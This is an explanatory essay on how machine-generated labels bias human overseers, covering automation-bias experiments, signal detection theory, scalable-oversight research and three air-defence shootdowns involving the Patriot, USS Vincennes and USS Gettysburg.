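# How machine-generated labels shape what human overseers notice

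## How a label changes what a reviewer sees, believes and reports

People who check a computer's work often see its verdict before they have looked at the evidence. Spelling and grammar checkers, for example, underline suspect words, and people can easily assume that anything not underlined is correct. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported an experiment in which 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, half of them with Microsoft Word's underlining and half without it. Without the software, students with high verbal test scores made 5 errors on average and students with lower scores made 12.3. With the software, the averages were 16 and 17. The four groups averaged only about eight students each, so the exact figures are not reliable, but the high scorers lost almost all of their advantage.

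The same arrangement exists in work with far higher stakes. Radar operators see a track already labelled "hostile", fingerprint examiners receive a candidate from a database search, radiologists read scans on which software has circled a spot, and people who grade language models read answers that the model presents as correct. A label is a short verdict, such as "hostile", "match", "malignant" or "correct", that accompanies an item before or during review. It may come from a machine, a database or another person. Framing is the wider description of a situation that leads someone to expect a particular thing, such as a warning that a car bomb is on its way. The reviewer is the person who must accept, correct or reject what a machine produced.

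### Oversight by people who see the answer first

Lawmakers rely on such reviewers as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to spell out what that would take. They define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its outputs or its use create risks. They argue that overseers' success in detecting errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to identify them and how well the available interventions work. They also warn against giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

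Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways for people to judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are, usually with AI help. A judge who knows the subject can solve a problem first and then compare answers, but one who cannot solve it starts from the system's answer and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. The help often comes from the same system or a similar one. In a method called debate, for example, two copies of a powerful model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them.

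Ideally that judge would not know which answer the model would give. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that real judges will often know or guess it. Judges may also presume that the model is competent, because they assume nobody would pay them to evaluate an incompetent one. Recchia and colleagues treat confirmation bias as a problem for scalable oversight because the label "correct" then comes from the same system the judges are checking.

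### Three steps at which an error can be lost

A reviewer who catches a machine's error has done three things in order: looked at the evidence that exposes the error, recognised from it that something is wrong, and reported the fault by rejecting the output, correcting it or raising an alarm. The chance of a catch is therefore a product:

P(caught) = P(looks at the evidence) × P(recognises the fault, given looking) × P(reports it, given recognition)

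This is the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, so it holds whatever the psychology behind each step. A reviewer who succeeds at each step nine times in ten catches 73% of errors. One who looks only half the time can catch at most half, however sharp or outspoken. The formula is mainly useful for finding which step failed, because the remedies differ. A clearer display would not help an officer who saw the contradiction but had no authority to act on it.

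Labels can affect all three steps. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, or searching less because a machine has already checked. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines it more briefly as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. A reviewer who searches less is less likely to look at the relevant evidence. Excess weight does harm mostly at the reporting step, when a reviewer who has noticed a conflict decides that the machine is probably right.

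Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence so that it fits what one already believes. It directs the reviewer's search towards evidence that would support the label. It also impairs recognition, because the reviewer sees an ambiguous shape on a screen as the thing the label named. Anchoring, the influence of a first-seen value or verdict on a later judgment, mainly affects recognition. The reviewer examines the evidence but reaches a judgment too close to the label. Framing can have similar effects before any label exists, by determining which evidence seems worth examining.

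These assignments are rough, because a bias can act at more than one step and different biases can produce the same behaviour. An accident investigator can seldom tell which bias affected an operator, but can often establish whether the operator opened the relevant display.

### Omission and commission errors in the laboratory

An omission error is missing something because the machine did not point to it, and a commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in a simulated flight task, with a control group that had no machine.

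Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft symbol passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt six times when a response was due, and six times it recommended a response that the instruments contradicted.

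*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, shows that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false prompts (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. The result for missed events is the better evidence because both groups faced identical events, whereas the 65% has no baseline, since students without the aid had no prompts to obey.

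The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it was about 82% reliable both in announcing events and in recommending responses, when it was 94% reliable in each. Blind trust therefore does not explain these numbers very well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Professionals have shown a similar gap between belief and behaviour. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots received a false engine-fire message during a simulated flight. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, but they later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

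A person who makes a commission error may not have checked the other instruments, or may have checked them and sided with the computer. Skitka tried to decide between these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined that a flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing, and the experimenters varied the stated reliability of each source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choice was 0.01, and students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Averages were just as close to zero in scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant, although people in those scenarios leaned towards whichever source called for action. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to check. But a written scenario shows people the contradiction and removes the workload, so it cannot show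 whether they would have registered it on a busy screen.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) observed the steps separately in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the log recorded which readings each student had opened. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen.

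Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the false diagnosis implied, although the actual flow was much lower. One student knew about the contradiction but followed the aid anyway and could not clearly say why. If we count the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis as having looked, the formula becomes 82/88 × 78/82 × 77/78, or roughly 0.93 × 0.95 × 0.99, which gives the observed rejection rate of 87.5%.

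Eleven people are too few to establish the proportions, but the first experiment in the same paper had a similar result. Of 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had checked all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues attribute this to inattention, which they call looking but not seeing. They consider confirmation bias unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings unambiguous. The three false memories in the second experiment leave some room for doubt, since confirmation bias would also produce memories that agree with the label. In either case, the students who checked all the readings failed to recognize the error, and anyone judging them by their clicks alone would have considered them diligent.

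Some kinds of warning and experience help more than others. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" on every prompt reduced errors. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. Among Manzey's students, 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once before. Ordinary practice seems to help less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

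### Sensitivity and the response threshold

A reviewer who catches fewer errors than before may have become worse at telling good items from bad ones, or may have become less willing to object. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, which can be weak or strong. Faulty items tend to give stronger impressions than sound ones, but impressions vary within each group, and some sound items seem more wrong than some faulty ones.

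Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two groups in units of their spread. It measures how well a reviewer can tell correct items from faulty ones, whatever the reviewer's readiness to object. The response threshold, written c and also known as the criterion, is the point on the line beyond which the reviewer objects, and so measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before reporting an error. At c = 0 the threshold lies midway between the groups, and a positive c means that the reviewer demands more. With bell-shaped groups of equal spread,

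hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A hit is an objection to a faulty item and a false alarm is an objection to a sound one. Researchers run the formulas backwards to estimate d′ and c from observed rates, as Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, did when they found that AI recommendations lowered people's evidence thresholds while overall accuracy stayed level.

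Take an invented batch of 1,000 items of which 50 are faulty. The table gives the expected results for five reviewers.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Faults caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral threshold | 1.5 | 0 | 39 | 215 | 77% |
| Raised threshold | 1.5 | 1 | 20 | 38 | 93% |
| Reduced sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 215 | 75% |
| Neutral threshold, but examines only half the items and passes the rest | 1.5 | 0 | 19 | 108 | 86% |
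| Never objects | – | – | 0 | 0 | 95% |

When the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the reviewer catches about half as many faults, but overall accuracy rises from 77% to 93%. Sound items outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so avoiding 177 false alarms raises accuracy far more than missing 19 extra faults lowers it. The reviewer who never objects has the highest accuracy in the table but provides no oversight, so accuracy alone cannot show whether oversight works.

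The number of faults caught also doesn't show whether a reviewer has become less sensitive to faults or stricter about reporting them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point about vigilance research in *Beyond detection rate*. Experimenters long took a falling detection rate as a sign of failing attention, although a stricter threshold produces the same fall. The reviewer with the raised threshold and the reviewer with reduced sensitivity both catch 20 faults, and they can be distinguished only by their false alarms, 38 for the first and 215 for the second. Telling the less sensitive reviewer to report more would mostly produce more false alarms.

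Signal detection theory cannot show from hit and false-alarm rates alone whether a reviewer looked at an item. The reviewer in the earlier example discriminates well and has a neutral threshold, but examines only half the items. An analyst who knew only this person's hit and false-alarm rates would calculate a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about 0.75, and would report weak discrimination and a strict threshold. Separating looking from recognising and reporting requires a record of what the reviewer examined, such as Manzey's click log.

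Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI. Material from the machine need not make an overseer more lenient, at least when the overseer is an AI. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements, and varied the accompanying account of how carefully an assistant had verified the choice. The models caught 99% to 100% of the planted errors throughout. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two of the five models barely changed. A test that counted only the errors caught would have missed this effect. The models were always shown the review that exposed each error, so the experiment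 leaves open what happens when the overseer has to find the evidence.

### When deference is reasonable

Following a machine is not in itself a bias. If a machine is right 95% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and the person can't tell which of the machine's answers are wrong, accepting all of them is the best policy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyzes this with a signal detection model of advice-taking. A general readiness to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can hurt when the person is more accurate. When the two are about equally accurate, a neutral attitude is best.

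People often under-rely on machines, giving correct output less weight than it deserves. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* collects examples from radiology, baggage screening and face matching in which people assisted by a better machine did worse than the machine alone. It attributes this partly to people's wish to contribute and partly to their tendency to underestimate the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the people were better than the AI to begin with, however, the combination outperformed either alone.

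A high threshold for objecting can also be correct. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can adjust the criterion to the payoffs of hits and false alarms. In the invented batch, if a missed fault is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is c = ln(19/k)/d′. The neutral threshold is right only if a miss is 19 times as bad. At a ratio of about 4, the reviewer should choose c = 1 and let 30 faults through. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is close to 2, and an ideal reviewer catches about 6 of the 50 faults, which would look from outside like a clear case of automation bias.

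So a count of accepted errors does not establish that a label did harm. One has to compare the reviewer with somebody: either an unaided reviewer who sees the same items or an ideal one who makes the best use of the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) develops the ideal comparison. Let R be the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker, B the score of the actual person, and Rᵐ the best score open to someone who follows the machine exactly as often as that person does but chooses the occasions perfectly. The shortfall then splits in two:

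R − B = (R − Rᵐ) + (Rᵐ − B)

The difference R − Rᵐ is the loss from relying on the machine too much or too little overall. The difference Rᵐ − B is the loss from failing to tell when the machine is the better guide. Urging people to be more sceptical addresses only over-reliance. It doesn't help someone who disagrees with the machine about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases.

A judge who accepts every answer matches the model's accuracy but catches none of its errors. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether a proposed scalable oversight method beats this simple deference.

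In the flight experiment of Skitka and colleagues, whether the aid improved performance depends on which events are counted. The published abstract says that unaided participants outperformed those with the aid, which is true of the 12 events where the aid failed. On the 88 events where it worked, however, Skitka reports 83.03 correct responses with the aid and 71.85 without it. Over all 100 events the aided students did better, by 88.67 to 83.68, because they gained about eleven correct responses when the aid was right and lost about six when it was wrong. Whether the aid was worth using depends on how serious a missed event would have been.

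## Three air-defence shootdowns and the identifications on the screen

An air-defence crew that dismisses a real missile may be killed by it, while a crew that believes a false identification may shoot down an airliner or one of its own side's aircraft. Crews often have to decide within minutes, working from symbols and numbers on a screen without seeing the aircraft.

Investigators have reconstructed three such false alarms in some detail. A US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets in 2024. The common explanation that the crew trusted the machine is largely true of the Patriot crew but fits the Vincennes poorly, because the ship's computers held the right data and the crew believed something else.

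All three crews used identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship or battery sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. The system has several modes, including encrypted ones and one that civil aircraft also use. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

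### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. It had just begun its descent and was at almost 18,000 feet when a US Army Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry worked alongside US Army investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Board's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

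The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired, as their self-defence rules allowed.

The Patriot's computer assigned the symbol by comparing each track's flight profile and other characteristics, including any failure to answer IFF, with stored criteria. These criteria were very broad because they were based on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In signal-detection terms, the computer had a low threshold for classifying a track as a missile, which can be sensible if its operators are able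 to reject false alarms.

The crew's own check was unlikely to reveal the error. Under the computer's rule, the missing IFF reply already counted as evidence of a missile, so their query gave them no new information. The computer would not have classified the Tornado as a missile if the aircraft's encrypted transponder had been working. The Board concluded that the transponder had failed, most probably because it lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested it before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.

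Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have replied in that mode either. Information from outside the battery would have been more useful, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Waiting might have been enough to prevent the shootdown, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

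Instructors taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board found that the crew were fully trained, although The Register (2004) carried a description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology". The problem was that the training concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Manzey's students accepted a wrong diagnosis far less often once they had seen their aid fail, and the Patriot crews' training seems to have given them little experience of the system failing.

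The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The panel put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile.

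At such a ratio even a very accurate classification rule produces doubtful labels. Suppose that the rule recognises every real missile and wrongly labels a fraction f of friendly flights. The chance that a given missile symbol is genuine is then

P(missile | symbol) = 1 / (1 + 4,000f)

About 91% of the rule's missile symbols are genuine if it mislabels one flight in 40,000, but only half are if it mislabels one in 4,000. The real share could be lower, because one flight might pass several of the roughly 60 Patriot units, and the panel estimated that there were millions of opportunities for a mistake. We cannot use this calculation to determine how far the Tornado's attackers should have trusted their symbol, since the ratio counts ballistic missiles and neither published summary gives the rule's error rate. But it explains why a crew trained for mass missile attacks would overestimate how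 reliable a symbol was when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

In April a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, The Register reported. In another incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly what had failed in these cases.

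### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose report the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's Aegis radar and combat system recorded its own data, so Fogarty's team could compare what the computers held at each second with what the crew remembered.

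People supplied both of the airliner's labels. As it crossed the coast, an operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy", as a standing order required for all tracks from Iran. About three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor announced that it was possibly an F-14 fighter, and another sailor tagged it "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain.

The second label began with a transponder mix-up. Throughout its flight, Flight 655 transmitted code 6760 in Mode 3, which civil and military aircraft share. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100 in Mode 2, a military mode. The supervisor had a separate IFF readout that accepted replies only from a chosen distance. He selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the readout did not follow the aircraft unless he adjusted it by hand.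 As the airliner's symbol moved out to sea, the readout still picked up replies from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield could have sent the code 1100 that he then attributed to the airliner.

The main Aegis system never recorded a Mode 2 reply from Flight 655. After the supervisor's announcement, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports on air tracks to the captain's team, queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode 3 reply, but the F-14 label remained. Several people also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported an F-14, which made the identification seem to have two sources. The man on duty there denied that the room had done so, though Fogarty thought it probably had.

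The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, commanders had warned of hostile action around the 4 July weekend, and an Iranian patrol aircraft was flying a course suited to guiding an attacker. The airliner also failed to answer repeated radio warnings. But the ship used the label in its warnings on the military distress frequency, addressing an "Iranian fighter" and an "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who heard those words would have had no reason to reply. On the civil frequency, the ship called an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening.

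The sharpest conflict between data and belief concerned altitude. The table compares the ship's recordings with what different crew members later remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Altitude one crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles, as the missiles left | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |
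| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

According to Fogarty, Captain Will Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began to report that it was descending, speaking in every gap on the internal voice circuit and, towards the end, shouting. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. By then he had known of a possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

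The display made the false report of a dive hard to catch. The large screens could show an aircraft's identity, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a figure on the small readout at each console, and a reader had to remember an earlier figure to tell whether it was rising or falling. The screens that everyone in command watched therefore showed the "F-14" tag but not the current altitude figures that contradicted the report.

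Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on an officer beside him to assess the air threat. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the report that this officer made no attempt to check the reported descent, although a quick look at the readout in front of him would have shown a climb. A single look would have shown only the altitude at that moment, not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, but a reading above 12,000 feet would have been hard to reconcile with a reported dive from 11,000. The officer told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He trusted the men making the reports because he had worked with them.

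#### Scenario fulfilment and its rivals

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the coordinator had reported a dive that his own console contradicted. Drawing on their advice, he suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator had become convinced the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run and then unconsciously distorted the data to fit. In the earlier formula, this is confirmation bias at the step of recognising a fault.

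The explanation is plausible, but Fogarty offered two simpler ones. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitudes. Or he may have misread his console and swapped the distance and altitude. The medical experts arrived after the hearings had closed, and the recordings could not show what the coordinator had perceived. Fogarty wrote only that the coordinator "appears to have" distorted the data.

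A reassigned track number may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, numbered the same aircraft 4131, and the ships' computers correctly merged the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. Anyone on the Vincennes who entered the old number after that would have seen the strike aircraft's details, and the recordings show that one operator selected 4474 for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, but the airliner's actual speed was about 380.

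The match is suggestive but proves little. Fogarty found that the number 4131 never stood for two aircraft at once during the engagement and concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred. That rules out the data link as the source of the error, but not the possibility that someone typed an outdated number. No evidence shows that the coordinator or the captain did so. Part of the remembered altitude also has another explanation, because Fogarty traced one sailor's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

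Some people objected to the identification. One officer in the Vincennes' combat information centre jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand. Rogers also turned down a request to fire at 20 miles, because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions an F-14 would normally give off. He was weighing the evidence, but much of it reached him through people who were already sure the aircraft was an F-14.

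The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the F-14 label had mattered. Crist thought that the final report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 identification the aircraft would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the label that mattered was the earlier one, which the crew gave by default to aircraft from Iran. Crowe had also at first wrongly told the public that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

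### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

In December 2024, the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, was directing air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December (22 December locally), the cruiser fired at a US F/A-18 returning to the carrier, and about a minute later at another. The first crew ejected before the missile destroyed their jet. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Both crews survived.

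The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many conclusions redacted. According to Air Force Times, the consoles showed the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The published accounts by Air Force Times, TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) do not explain whether software or an operator first identified the jets as cruise missiles.

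They are clearer about why "friendly" was missing. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently. It sometimes displayed stale information, failed to show replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode, or failed to match replies to radar tracks. Link 16, the data link through which friendly forces share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. TWZ reported that the people on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The label "unknown" reflected the state of their equipment, but they read it as information about the aircraft.

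A working system might have prevented the shot whatever the crew believed. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the website Station HYPO, the ship automatically challenges a target before launching a missile and cannot fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If so, the cruiser's missile system cannot have registered such a reply from either jet.

Context made the missing IFF replies look more sinister. The strike group faced a real threat, and a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said it had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones around that time. Observers on the Gettysburg also mistakenly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which would have made anything still flying towards the carrier suspect, with or without IFF. The cruiser had taken no part in planning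 the night's air strikes and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, its captain was surprised enough to telephone his superiors.

The crew also had less radar information than usual. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. The published accounts do not include the time between the cruise-missile identification and the first shot.

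#### Five minutes without an order

The strike group's judge advocate, its military lawyer, was the first on the staff to see a sign of the mistake. At 11:25 the lawyer saw "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, on what the crew had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, the staff officer who could have intervened, gave no order to break off, hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

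The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about one minute, so most of the five-minute delay came after the second launch and could not have caused it. A prompt order in that first minute might have spared the second jet. According to Task & Purpose, investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stepped in to stop the second shot. The remaining minutes still carried a risk because the ship was tracking a third friendly jet, although it never fired at it.

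Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but failed to provide what the Navy calls "forceful backup", which means pressing a correction until the person in charge responds. The investigators attributed this failure to weak cohesion and a shortage of joint training. TWZ also reports confusion about what the ship was shooting at, and calls to cease fire that were ignored or unheard. These findings describe conditions in which an officer might stay silent, but they do not establish what the battle watch captain understood at 11:25 or why no order followed.

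Of the three crews, the Gettysburg's got furthest through the three steps. Most of the evidence that would have exposed the error was missing from the cruiser's screens before the first shot. Once firing began, somebody looked at the right display and recognised friendly aircraft, but the order did not come in time.

### Testing the common summary

The table sets the three cases side by side.

| | Patriot, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
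|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Anti-radiation missile", from the computer | "Assumed enemy" and "F-14", from the crew | "Unknown" and cruise missile, origin of the latter unclear |
| Crew's belief | A missile was attacking the battery | An F-14 was diving to attack | Cruise missiles were approaching and friendly jets had landed |
| Contrary evidence | Little within the battery's reach | Recorded climb, Mode 3 code, position in an air corridor, one officer's objection | Friendly symbols and a radio call at about the time of firing |
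| Time | About 1 minute | About 3 minutes 40 seconds, of which the last 20 to 30 followed the first false report of a dive | Unpublished for the first shot, then about 1 minute to the second |

One way to test whether a crew trusted the machine too much is to ask what would have happened if they had trusted it less. The Patriot crew might then have waited, and the Tornado would probably have survived. The claim of too much trust fits this case, as long as it isn't used to blame the crew. The Army had taught them to trust the system, they had a minute to decide, and no information within easy reach contradicted the symbol. The RAF's Board listed eight contributory factors, including the airspace routes and the Tornado's transponder.

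In the Tornado case the crew decided to launch, although SpaceNews summarised the 2005 findings as saying that the Patriots had "too much autonomy", which can suggest that the system fired by itself. The RAF's Board listed "autonomous" operation among its factors, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and better links between systems. More control would have achieved little without better links, because an operator with more authority but the same screen would still have had a missile symbol and a silent transponder to go on.

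Less trust in the computers would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, and training them to be more suspicious of automation could have made matters worse. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data. The crew did believe one machine, the supervisor's IFF readout, but they connected its reply to the wrong aircraft. After that they relied mostly on one another. Rogers trusted his air-warfare adviser, and the adviser trusted the petty officers, while the aircraft's altitude, which all of them could have read, kept rising.

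Blaming only the operators is also too simple. Aegis worked as designed, but the design left altitude off the large screens and let an IFF readout stay fixed on an airfield while the selected aircraft flew away. When Fogarty's findings leaked in 1988, Time reported that blame had fallen "not on the machines but on the men who were operating them". But Crowe asked for further work on the displays and for a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also promised modifications, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

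The Gettysburg case falls between the other two. Before firing, the crew trusted failing equipment, and more doubt about the IFF would have helped. But once the display correctly showed friendly symbols, the people who saw or heard of the correction did not act on it quickly enough. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives, according to officials quoted by TWZ.

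All three crews also took silence as evidence of hostility. The Tornado did not answer IFF, the airliner did not answer the radio, and the Gettysburg's equipment showed no valid replies from the jets. On the screen, an aircraft that seemed silent because of a faulty transponder, a busy pilot or a broken receiver looked the same as an enemy. How much silence should count depends on how often harmless aircraft are silent, which each crew either underestimated or had no way of knowing.

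### Hindsight and the mistakes that nobody investigated

Contrary evidence that looks obvious to an investigator, who already knows the answer, may have been very hard for the crew to pick out. Readers of the Fogarty report know that code 6760 belonged to an airliner, so the number stands out to them, but in the ship's combat information centre it was one item among many. A gun had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment to the floor. The recordings show one operator pressing the same request button more than 20 times because the inexperienced officer coordinating the ship's air defence had not completed the authorisation sequence.

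Verdicts also depend on what information investigators count as available to a captain. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information that Rogers had received and used, and found that he had acted prudently. The Gettysburg's investigators judged its captain's decision by "the totality of information available" to him and found it wrong. Rogers would have fared worse by that standard, because his ship's computers held the correct altitude. The difference between the verdicts therefore does not reliably show how differently the two captains behaved.

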